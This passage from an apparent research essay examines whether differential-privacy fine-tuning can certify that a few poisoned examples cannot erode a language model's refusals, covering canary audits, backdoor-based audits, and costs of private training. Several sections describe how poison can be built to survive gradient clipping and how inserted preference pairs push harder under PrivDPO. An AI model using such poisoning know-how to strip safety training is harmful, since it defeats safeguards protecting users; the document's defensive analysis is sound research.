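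Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while in tests by outsiders the best resisted several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about how these defences erode under continued training. As with a certified radius, attacks can lower the number of steps a developer can claim, but they can't prove a minimum that the defence will withstand.

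The remaining proposals limit the attacker's control over training. Rosati and colleagues point to hardware that checks the software it runs, and to forms of encryption that let someone use a model without seeing its weights. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a partly open release, in which users can train most of the weights while the provider freezes, encrypts or otherwise protects a small part that matters for safety. The attacker controls the data, the optimiser and the rest of the training process but can update only the exposed weights, and has a small budget in the experiments. Freezing alone wouldn't be enough, because anyone with a readable copy of the protected weights can unfreeze them. Encryption could keep them fixed, but a proof would still have to show that no change to the exposed weights can bypass them.

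## Can planted test examples measure how far refusal can be moved?

A provider that controls its own training can test a claimed bound by planting examples, called canaries, in the training data and measuring how strongly they affect the finished model. If the effect is larger than the claimed ε or μ allows, the claim is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) traces such audits back to 2013. Most of them check whether a model leaks its training records, but the same statistics work for refusal if the auditor changes what it plants and what it measures.

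### From guesses to a lower bound

The auditor writes a set of canaries, plants a random subset in the training data and holds back the rest. After training, it guesses which canaries were planted. For a language model, it usually bases the guess on the loss. Training on a text makes that text more probable under the model, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. The held-out canaries must come from the same source as the planted ones, or the auditor might succeed by noticing that the two sets read differently.

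Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of planted canaries that the auditor correctly calls planted, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of held-out canaries that it wrongly calls planted. The models that lead to a guess of "planted" form a set, so differential privacy limits how much more often training with the canary can produce one of them:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

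Suppose the TPR is 30% and the FPR is 1%. With δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 30, so ε is at least 3.4. Under μ-GDP, μ must be at least Φ⁻¹(0.30) − Φ⁻¹(0.01), which is −0.52 + 2.33, or about 1.8. If the provider had claimed an ε of 1, its proof or its code would be wrong.

Those figures ignore sampling error. Suppose the rates come from 500 training runs with a canary and 500 without it, so that the auditor guessed "planted" in 150 of the first and 5 of the second. At 95% confidence, the true TPR could be as low as 26.0% and the true FPR as high as 2.3%. The audit then shows only that ε is at least 2.4 and μ at least 1.3. Most of the drop in these bounds comes from uncertainty about the FPR, because five events are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

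### Poisoned examples as canaries

Ma and colleagues had shown that differential privacy limits what poisoned data can do. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned the argument around: if poisoning has a large effect, ε can't be small. They trained many models with and without k poisoned examples and applied a yes-or-no test to each. If the test flags a share p₁ of the poisoned models and p₀ of the clean ones, group privacy implies (with δ = 0) that

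ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

A standard backdoor, a white square in the corner of some clothing photographs, worked poorly as a planted test. When training clipped the gradients but added no noise, the measured ε never exceeded 0.11, even though such training has no finite ε. The measurement was low because the backdoor relied on large gradients, which clipping shortened. Jagielski and colleagues instead designed poison that pushes the model in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, so that even a small push is detectable. When they trained without noise from fixed initial weights, their test separated the poisoned models from the clean ones perfectly. With 500 models of each kind, this result shows with 99% confidence that ε is at least 4.54/k.

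Each audit used about 2,000 models, half to choose the test's threshold and half to measure the rates. This was feasible because the largest networks had only two layers of 32 units, in some cases on top of a frozen pretrained network.

When the models did train with noise, the audits' lower bounds on ε were far below the proven upper bounds. For a claimed ε of 4 on the clothing photographs, the best lower bound was 0.89 with fixed initial weights. With the usual random initial weights, it was between 0.08 and 0.54, depending on the clipping limit. Fixed initial weights are closer to fine-tuning, where every run begins from the same safety-trained model.

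### Auditing a language model in one run

Few auditors can fine-tune a language model 2,000 times. In 2023 Steinke and colleagues published a method that needs only one run, because it plants many canaries at once. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,000 canaries, planted a random half, and guessed whether a canary had been planted only for the 100 they were most confident about. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, they are no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than to get that many heads in 100 independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 that probability is 73%, so 84 correct guesses would refute a claim of ε = 1 at 99% confidence.

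Panda and colleagues' main advance was to end each canary with a token that the model had never seen in training, where earlier auditors had used random tokens. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5 0.5B, the TPR at a 1% FPR was 49.6% with unseen tokens and 4.2% with random ones. The simple formula turns those rates into ε estimates of 3.9 and 1.4. Both come from training with no privacy protection, so the lower estimate mostly reflects a weak canary.

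Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 using DP-SGD with a claimed ε of 4. Their best canaries gave a lower bound on ε of between 0.74 and 1.29 at 95% confidence, depending on the dataset and on which weights were trained. Random-token canaries never gave a bound above 0.13. Each canary appeared about 100 times during training in these runs. When each appeared only about once, the audit gave no lower bound above zero.

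This audit also couldn't have exposed a false claim of ε = 4. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown only that ε was at least 2.99, at 99% confidence, so an auditor would need more guesses to challenge that claim.

Optimizing the canaries can also strengthen an audit. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for image classifiers. It used gradient descent through the whole training process to adjust the pixels of 1,000 canaries, so that a model would have a low loss on planted canaries and a high loss on held-out ones. For a pretrained classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs with a claimed ε of 8, the average audited ε rose from 0.69 with randomly chosen photographs as canaries to 1.21 with optimized ones. With a claimed ε of 1, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

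| Audit | Claimed ε = 1 | Claimed ε = 4 | Claimed ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, small clothing classifier, fixed start | 0.15 | 0.89 | 1.90 |
| Boglioni and colleagues, fine-tuned photograph classifier | 0.12 | 0.59 | 1.21 |
| Panda and colleagues, GPT-2 | Not tested | Up to 1.29 | Not tested |

Some of the gap may exist because the proven limits are too loose, and some because the canaries are too weak. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that audits of DP-SGD are still far from matching the proven limit, even when the auditor sees more than the finished model. This is a problem for refusal because a certificate that ten hostile examples can't raise compliance from 2% to above 5% needs an ε of at most 0.092, and these one-run audits already detect very little at an ε of 1.

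### More natural canaries, planted more often

A token the model has never seen wouldn't occur in a real customer's data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead created canaries by prompting a language model to write office emails at a high sampling temperature. These mostly keep the form of an email but contain unlikely words. For each kind of canary, they planted 3,000 among about 466,000 real emails from the energy company Enron and held out another 3,000. They then fine-tuned an adapter for Gemma 3 12B and scored each canary by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability.

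For any cutoff on that score, Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) estimates μ. Mitchell and colleagues report the largest estimate over a range of cutoffs. With this many canaries, that estimate can't exceed 7.17. Choosing the cutoff on the same canaries tends to inflate the estimate, so it is better for comparing kinds of canary than for refuting a claim.

Each canary was planted 1, 3, 10 or 30 times, and the high-temperature emails were the easiest to detect at every count. Strings of random tokens were harder to detect with fewer than 30 copies. In tests on a smaller model, the easiest text to detect became less random as the adapter got smaller, apparently because a small adapter can't memorise text that is too random.

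Mitchell and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 1B with so little noise that the proven μ was about 13,000, or about 570 on the more realistic assumption that each canary appears in five batches. Only the high-temperature emails gave a μ estimate above 1.35, the level the researchers treat as concerning. An auditor using any of the older canaries would have found nothing concerning, even though the run had practically no guarantee.

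In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repeating an item in the fine-tuning data affects whether a model reproduces it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers between 1 and 50 times each, held out another 1,000, and fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters with three random seeds. They then gave each model the text that came before a planted item and checked whether the model completed the item. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the items planted 5 times, 64.4% of those planted 10 times and 94.7% of those planted 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced only 7.7% at 20 copies but 61.7% at 50. An audit that stopped at 10 copies would have found almost no leak in Gemma.

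Clipping without noise delayed the leak in some models, but Llama still reproduced every item that had 50 copies. Under DP-SGD with ε = 5, none of the 9,600 attempts succeeded. The privacy theorem doesn't explain that result, because 50 copies count as k = 50, so kε = 250 and the bound is vacuous. Either the actual protection was much stronger than the theorem guarantees, or a better attack would have succeeded.

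The study also shows that a test can detect planted items without predicting what the model will do with them. One membership test separated planted from held-out items almost perfectly for several ordinary fine-tuned models. But when Noor and colleagues used it to predict which planted items a model would reproduce, it scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plain loss scored 0.69 at that prediction. An audit of refusal should therefore measure refusal directly rather than infer it from how well planted items can be detected.

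### Measuring the shift in refusal

For refusal, the provider uses a set of k harmful examples as the canary and measures the compliance rate. It fine-tunes the model many times with the examples and many times without them, then compares the average rates.

Ma and colleagues' theorem already covers averages, and *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) restates the limit for the mean of any score between 0 and 1. The formulas for true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) therefore work for compliance too, if the FPR is replaced with the mean compliance of the clean runs and the TPR with the mean compliance of the poisoned runs.

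Suppose mean compliance is 1% in clean runs and 40% in runs with ten harmful examples. Ignoring δ, e^(10ε) must be at least 40, so these results would refute any claim that ε is below ln(40)/10, or about 0.37. For μ-GDP, 10μ must be at least Φ⁻¹(0.40) − Φ⁻¹(0.01), which is 2.07, so they would also refute any claim that μ is below about 0.21.

The low starting rate makes the test sensitive. Che and colleagues also bound how much k copies of an example can change a score's mean, whatever its starting value. Under that bound, a rise of 39 percentage points with k = 10 would rule out only values of ε below about 0.1.

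The same inequality applies to the refusal rate, and the auditor can use whichever version refutes more. For k = 10, the smallest values still possible are about:

| Mean compliance, clean → poisoned | ε from compliance | ε from refusal | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1% → 40% | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1% → 95% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 30% → 95% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The refusal version matters when ordinary task data have already caused much of the drop in refusal, as in the last row. A provider that calculated a single ε for all ten examples together using Ganesh's method should compare it with ln(40), about 3.7, without dividing by ten.

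An attack that raises compliance to 40% already caps the certified radius for any threshold below 40%. Converting the result to ε also limits what can be certified from ε alone at higher thresholds. If ε is at least 0.37 and the clean rate is 1%, the bound on compliance for 11 hostile examples is at least 58%. So no certificate that uses only ε can guarantee that this procedure's compliance stays below 50% for more than ten hostile examples, even with better accounting.

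A search found no published audit that compares refusal with and without k planted examples under a claimed ε or μ. The closest match was *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, which compares compliance before and after harmless fine-tuning. Its main experiment covers 105 fine-tuned models, with three seeds per setting and two judges from different model families. Much of that design would suit a refusal audit, but three seeds are too few to refute a claimed ε.

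### How many runs and which controls

The evidence comes from training runs, so testing more requests on the same model can't substitute for more runs. If one run draws unusual noise, all 330 answers from that model may change together.

The cheapest design scores each run as a yes or no. Before the audit, the provider picks a cutoff, say 20% compliance, and counts the runs that exceed it. Suppose all the poisoned runs exceed it and none of the clean runs do. With 12 runs of each kind, the true share of runs above the cutoff could still be as high as 26.5% for clean runs and as low as 73.5% for poisoned ones, at 95% confidence. The ratio of the poisoned share to the clean share would then be 2.78, just above the e^(10 × 0.1) = 2.72 that an ε of 0.1 allows. So 24 fine-tuning runs can be enough to refute a claim of 0.1, and a company that sells fine-tuning could easily afford them. Refuting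 a claim of 0.37 this way takes about 150 runs of each kind.

Comparing mean compliance directly takes more runs than using a cutoff if the auditor assumes nothing about how compliance varies from run to run. With 100 runs of each kind and observed means of 1% and 40%, a standard bound for averages rules out values of ε only up to about 0.14. A cutoff works better when the poison has a consistent effect, but comparing means works better when many poisoned runs move only partway.

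The clean and poisoned runs should start from the same safety-trained weights and use the same ordinary fine-tuning data, settings and code, with fresh training noise and batches in each run. If the provider trains an adapter, every run should also start it from the same values, because random starts often hid the effect of poison in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments. The clean runs must include the ordinary fine-tuning data, because comparing the poisoned models with the original model would count damage from harmless data as an effect of the hostile examples.

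The two datasets also have to differ in the way the guarantee describes. If it covers added examples, the poisoned dataset should be the clean one plus ten harmful examples. If the provider instead adds ten harmless examples to the clean dataset to keep the sizes equal, the datasets differ by ten removals and ten additions. That makes 20 changes, so the result that refuted an ε of 0.37 refutes only an ε of 0.18. Runs with the harmless examples are still useful as a third group, because they show whether the harmful content caused the damage or any ten extra examples would have.

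The provider should choose the hostile examples, their number and the cutoff in preliminary runs, then leave those runs out of the final count. If it tries four values of k at 99% confidence each and reports the best, the overall confidence can be as low as 96%. The provider can also use the preliminary runs to look for examples that still work under clipping.

The judge's accuracy matters less here than for a certificate. Differential privacy limits every measurement of the finished model, even an inaccurate one. As long as the judge treats clean and poisoned models alike, mislabeled answers can make a real effect harder to detect but can't cause a false refutation.

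Refusal is difficult to audit in a single run because the harmful examples all affect the same overall compliance rate. A provider could try to separate their effects with backdoors. It would write 1,000 random trigger strings, plant half of them in examples that answer a harmful request, and later test which strings lead the model to give harmful answers. Some of the strings it left out might also start to work, which would weaken the audit but would not make it refute a true claim.

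### When an audit finds nothing

An audit gives a lower bound on how far hostile examples can move a model, but a certificate needs an upper bound. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if the auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured that the code satisfies it at the chosen level of confidence. That level covers only sampling error in the attack the auditor tried. In Panda and colleagues' tests at 99% confidence, random-token canaries failed to show any leakage, while better canaries showed that ε was at least about 1 for the same kind of training. Mitchell and colleagues are more careful, and call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for treating a model as private.

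Audits for memorised text may also miss a change in refusals. Che and colleagues prove that a model can memorise a text without making it recoverable, and that a text can be fully recoverable from a model without showing up in loss-based scores. They also demonstrated the second case in language models of more than a billion parameters, where a single prompt recovered a planted text word for word but standard audits did not detect it. This required control of the training run, so a contributor who only adds examples could not do the same. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strange canaries that are easiest to detect from a model's loss have little influence on the text it generates. A provider could therefore measure a high ε using nonsense tokens that don't affect refusals, or a low ε using canaries unrelated to refusal.

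Conversely, a refusal audit can miss violations that are detectable in the weights. For example, dividing by the expected batch size can break DP-SGD's guarantee by slightly changing the noise level. Someone who inspects all the weights might detect that change, but nobody would see it in the refusals.

Results from one set of training settings also don't transfer to another with the same ε. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on profiles of fictitious authors. They varied only the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 8, and selected models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement on the task. Some of these models could name the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned almost none.

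A provider that finds refusals intact at ε = 8 therefore can't assume they will survive under other settings, even with a smaller ε. A proven bound applies to every setting with the same ε, but at ε = 8 it guarantees nothing against even one hostile example. The provider would also have to repeat the audit for each new starting model, since Bakman and colleagues proved that two models with identical answers can respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

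## What does a useful bound cost in data and performance?

Researchers who train language models with differential privacy usually choose an ε far too large to protect refusals. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) tests values from 1 to 50. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* covers 1 to 10, and *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* includes a run of DP-SGD at 16. Certifying that ten hostile examples can't raise compliance from 2% to above 5% requires an ε of at most 0.092, and certifying the same for fifty examples requires at most 0.018.

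The gap exists because a privacy guarantee only requires limiting the effect of one person's record, while a refusal certificate requires limiting the combined effect of all the attacker's examples and still letting the model learn from everyone else's.

### Why small datasets suffer most

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to a batch's summed gradient whatever the batch size, so a larger batch makes the average gradient less noisy. In the simplest case, the provider uses the whole dataset at every step. Suppose it takes 30 steps, clips gradients to length 1 and wants the 2%-to-5% certificate for ten added examples. It then needs a μ of at most 0.041, and so a σ of √30/0.041, or about 134. With N examples, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient is 134/N.

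If every example pushed the weights the same way at full length, the data would move them by 30 times the learning rate over the run. The noise partly cancels from step to step, so it grows only with √30. For an adapter with 10 million weights, this gives:

| Examples (N) | Noise per weight, each step | Largest signal in one direction, relative to the noise there | Total length of the noise, relative to the largest signal |
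|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.45 | 12 | 258 |
| 3,000 | 0.045 | 123 | 26 |
| 30,000 | 0.0045 | 1,227 | 2.6 |
| 300,000 | 0.00045 | 12,270 | 0.26 |

The third column is N times μ. The gradients of real examples only partly align. If a tenth of each gradient points in a shared direction, the 12 in the first row falls to 1.2, and 300 examples can barely train the model even on what they have in common.

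Smaller batches don't improve the ratio. Each example takes part in fewer steps, so the provider can use a smaller σ, but each step also averages over fewer examples. Under the approximation μ ≈ q√T/σ, these two effects cancel and the ratio stays at Nμ. (The approximation fails when σ is very small, and small batches then do worse.) Since the certificate fixes kμ at about 0.41, the ratio is about 0.41 × N/k. A provider can raise it only by collecting more data, tolerating fewer hostile examples or accepting a weaker threshold.

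The last column probably overstates the damage, because most of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect the model's answers. Du and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on Wikipedia text. At the same ε, the larger model predicted text better with three of the four fine-tuning methods, even though it had more weights to add noise to.

### Measured losses

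Differential privacy made the models predict text less well with all four fine-tuning methods, and a smaller ε made them worse. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, the usual kind of small adapter, still performed fairly well. Prefix-tuning, which trains only some extra vectors supplied to each layer, performed badly, especially in the larger model. Du and colleagues suggest that noise does more harm when a method relies on a few weights. They tested old models without safety training, so their results don't show how privacy affects refusals.

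The table below gives more recent figures from preference training. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs for which training raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the other answer. The reward score is another model's rating of the answers.

| Method | Model | ε | Private | Not private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, whole examples | Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 55% accuracy | 64% |
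| PrivDPO, preference labels only | Qwen2.5 3B | 1 | 63.6% accuracy | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO, preference labels only | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 64.9% accuracy | 66.2% |
| DP-AdamW | Llama 8B | 1 | 1.49 score | 1.87 |
| DP-AdamW | Llama 8B | 3 | 1.88 score | 1.87 |

The first three rows come from *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* and use Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. DP-SGD learned almost nothing, even at ε = 16. It lowered the DPO loss on the test set from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.62. Varying the clipping limit between 0.1 and 100 made no clear difference. Training took six times as long and needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory on each GPU, because clipping each example's gradient is incompatible with the usual way of splitting a large model across machines.

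That run used a σ of 0.37 and batches of 64, so each weight's average gradient had noise of 0.0058. Over 3 billion weights, the noise vector was about 317 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. The small batches made the result worse than necessary. Each example appeared only once, so σ depended only on ε, and batches of 4,096 would have cut the noise in the average by a factor of 64 at the same ε, though the run would then have had only about 39 steps. Under the same accounting, the ten-example certificate would need a σ of about 24, which is 66 times the σ of the failed run.

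I wouldn't rely on the last two rows, from *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, although they look far more encouraging. The same results include a score of 1.60 at ε = 0, which is higher than the score at ε = 1, even though ε = 0 would require infinite noise. The printed algorithm also clips the average gradient of a batch of 256 and adds noise scaled to the clipping limit. At the same σ, this adds 256 times as much noise to the average as DP-SGD does, which makes it hard to believe that privacy didn't reduce performance at ε = 3. Even if the scores are right, the bound at ε = 3 allows one hostile example to raise a clean-run compliance rate of 2% to as much as 40%, and it is vacuous for two hostile examples.

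Developers can also apply differential privacy from the start of training. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduces a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy throughout, on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models. In August 2026, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* still described private pretraining as mainly limited to models of about that size.

Private pretraining would limit what a few poisoned web pages could do, but it wouldn't protect refusals from later fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected, and a fine-tuning certificate likewise wouldn't cover a backdoor planted during pretraining.

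### Protecting the preference but not the example

PrivDPO comes close to ordinary performance because it protects much less than DP-SGD does. It modifies DPO, which trains on prompts with two answers each, one marked as preferred. PrivDPO assumes the text is public and hides only which answer the annotator preferred.

This takes little noise because of how DPO works. For a given pair, the update lies along a direction v that depends only on the text. Its size along v is proportional to a number ψ between 0 and 1, which is larger when the model favours the wrong answer. Reversing the label changes ψ to ψ − 1 and nothing else. PrivDPO therefore replaces ψ with

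ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).

At the start of training, ψ is 0.5. With ε = 1, PrivDPO replaces it with 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in the other 27%. These values still average 0.5, so the errors tend to cancel over many examples, but a single update gives only weak evidence about the annotator's choice.

Performance drops slightly at ε = 1 and more at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the reward margin, which measures how strongly training favoured the preferred answers, was only 35% to 39% of ordinary DPO's for the three models tested on HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 chose PrivDPO's answers over ordinary DPO's in 40% to 49% of comparisons.

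PrivDPO gives a refusal certificate against an attacker who can only reverse labels. Its guarantee has no δ term, so k reversals multiply the expected compliance rate by at most e^(kε). If the rate is 0.1% without reversals and ε = 0.5, the bound after 12 reversals is 40%. Under the stricter limit, which allows a rise from 2% to 5%, the certified radius is one reversal. These figures assume one pass over the data, and a second pass would double ε.

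An attacker who inserts whole examples also chooses the text, and so chooses v. PrivDPO doesn't cap the length of v, so its guarantee doesn't limit the effect of such an example. The randomisation can even strengthen the attack. At ε = 0.5 and ψ = 0.5, an inserted pair pushes the model about four times as hard as in ordinary DPO, although 38% of the time it pushes against the attacker's aim.

The preparatory stage also gives attackers a way to insert harmful behavior. Developers usually fine-tune on the preferred answers before DPO. That would reveal the preferences, so PrivDPO trains equally on both answers. If an attacker inserts a harmful answer, the model learns to produce it at this stage, even if the label marks it as the worse of the two. The paper doesn't test poisoned data.

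*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* considers privacy and corrupted labels together. It assumes that an answer's quality is a weighted sum of known features and that an attacker can change a fraction α of the labels, but not the text. If the data cover all the features well enough, the shortfall from the best achievable result is at most a constant times

α + c(ε)/√n, where c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

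for n labels that the attacker corrupts before randomisation. If the corruption comes afterwards, the first term becomes c(ε)α.

At ε = 1, c(ε) is about 2.2, and at ε = 0.1 it is 20. Keeping the second term as small as it would be without privacy therefore takes about five times as much data at ε = 1 and 400 times as much at ε = 0.1. More data reduces the first term if the attacker controls a fixed number of labels, but not if the attacker controls a fixed fraction of them.

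The order matters because the learning method scales up the randomised labels to correct for the noise. If annotators randomise their own labels, a hostile annotator can skip the randomising, and the correction then magnifies the false label. A provider that wants both privacy and resistance to poisoning should collect the labels first and randomise them itself, as PrivDPO does. But the theorem bounds a loss of average reward, and that loss, like the average loss in the stability bounds, could stay small even if the model answered every harmful request.

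### Could the noise itself weaken refusal?

None of these private-training studies measured compliance with harmful requests. The 300-example case shows why that measurement is needed, because the noise can move the weights further than the hostile examples can. Ignoring how early steps change later gradients, ten hostile examples can move the weights in any one direction by about one learning-rate unit over the 30 steps, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 2.4 units.

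The certificate works only if the noise routinely moves the model further, in whatever direction the attacker would choose, than the attacker can. If a shift of that size undoes refusals, many clean runs will comply with harmful requests too, and the bound will start from a high p. Along any one direction, the noise is as likely to push towards refusal as away from it, but it acts in all directions at once.

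With 30,000 examples, both movements are a hundred times smaller at the same learning rate, so refusals should survive more easily. A small dataset therefore creates two problems for the provider, because the model learns less of the task and its refusals are exposed to more noise. *Panacea* found that noise made an already damaged model less harmful, but this doesn't show whether noise would damage intact refusals.

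### Clipping and light noise without a proof

A provider could give up the certificate and use clipping with a little noise as an ordinary defence. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. They found that DP-SGD made models more robust to several attacks, even with too little noise for meaningful privacy. This defence is suited to preserving refusals because harmful answers tend to produce large gradients in a safety-trained model.

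Du and colleagues provide newer evidence, though it concerns memorisation. They planted about 92 copies of a sentence containing a secret code in the Wikipedia data, making up 0.25% of the samples. After ordinary full fine-tuning or LoRA, the models could reproduce the code. With DP-SGD's clipping and noise (applied through the Adam optimiser), the code became much harder to recover, even at ε = 50. Group privacy doesn't explain this result, because its bound for 92 copies at ε = 50 is e^4600.

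The paper also measured how well an attacker could tell which texts had been in the training data. On a scale where 50% is chance, the attack scored 97.8% against GPT-2 XL after ordinary full fine-tuning and about 58% after private training. Reducing ε further made little difference. In these tests, most of the practical benefit came at values of ε that give almost no guarantee for a group of examples.

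But nobody had designed that sentence to survive clipping. Jagielski and colleagues' standard backdoor also did badly against clipped gradients, but they then built poison that worked despite the clipping. An attacker can also benefit from how gradients add up. If 10,000 clean examples push in unrelated directions, their gradients, each clipped to length 1, sum to a length of about 100. A hundred hostile examples that all push the same way reach the same length with only about 1% of the data.

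Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Aggregator Cheats* that clipping and adding the most noise that kept training stable did not stop a backdoor in models trained jointly by several organisations. The attacker was the central server, which could fine-tune the combined model after the noise was added, so the result doesn't show how well noise works against poisoned data.

### The price of limiting safety loss directly

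Differential privacy restricts everything the model learns from a few examples. A provider could instead restrict only the loss of safety. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to do this: adding safety examples to the training loss with a weight λ, and keeping the model's parameters within a fixed distance of those of the safety-trained model.

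The first method's guarantee limits the safety gap, which is how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts the safety data's answers than the best possible model would. If the safety data match the real harmful requests and their answers exactly, the gap is at most 2C/λ, where C limits how negative the log-probability of any answer can be. This bound doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data, so it holds even if the whole dataset is hostile. If every answer in the safety data is a refusal, a gap of G limits the compliance rate to 1 − e^(−G), which is just under 5% for a gap of 0.05.

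The constants make this guarantee much less useful than it sounds. There are roughly 10²⁵⁵ possible fifty-token answers, and their probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so at least one must have a log-probability of −588 or lower. C is therefore at least 588, and λ would have to be about 23,500 to bring the bound on the gap down to 0.05. If 1% of real harmful requests were of a kind missing from the safety data, another term in the proof would add about 24 to the bound and make it vacuous.

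A second theorem shows that the extra task loss is at most λ times a sum over prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. Each of these prompts contributes its fraction of the safety data, multiplied by a measure of how much the two datasets' answers to it disagree. If there are no shared prompts, the bound is zero. With λ at 23,500, a single prompt that makes up 0.01% of the safety data could add 2.4 to the bound if its disagreement is 1.

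Both theorems assume that training finds the exact minimum of the combined loss and that the model can represent all the target behaviours. In practice, neither assumption holds. Real models also generalise between prompts, so the two sets of data can conflict even if they share no prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 7B, using general instructions as a stand-in for safety data and values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. As predicted, fine-tuning on code, whose prompts had little in common with those instructions, lost the least task performance. They measured the loss on ordinary instructions, not refusals, and their λ values were tens of thousands of times too small for the 5% bound.

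For the second method, the safety gap can grow by at most the allowed distance times the steepness of the safety loss near the starting point. Nobody knows this steepness for a full-size model. The matching theorem guarantees that task performance improves by g²/(2L), where g is the length of the task gradient at the start and L limits how fast that gradient changes. This guarantee holds only if the model may move at least g/L, but the theorem omits that condition, so as stated it applies even when the allowed distance is zero.

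With g = 1 and L = 10, for example, the guaranteed improvement is 0.05 at a distance of 0.1 but only 0.0095 at a distance of 0.01. In the Llama experiments, limiting the distance could keep the safety gap small, but it reduced task performance more than adding safety data did.
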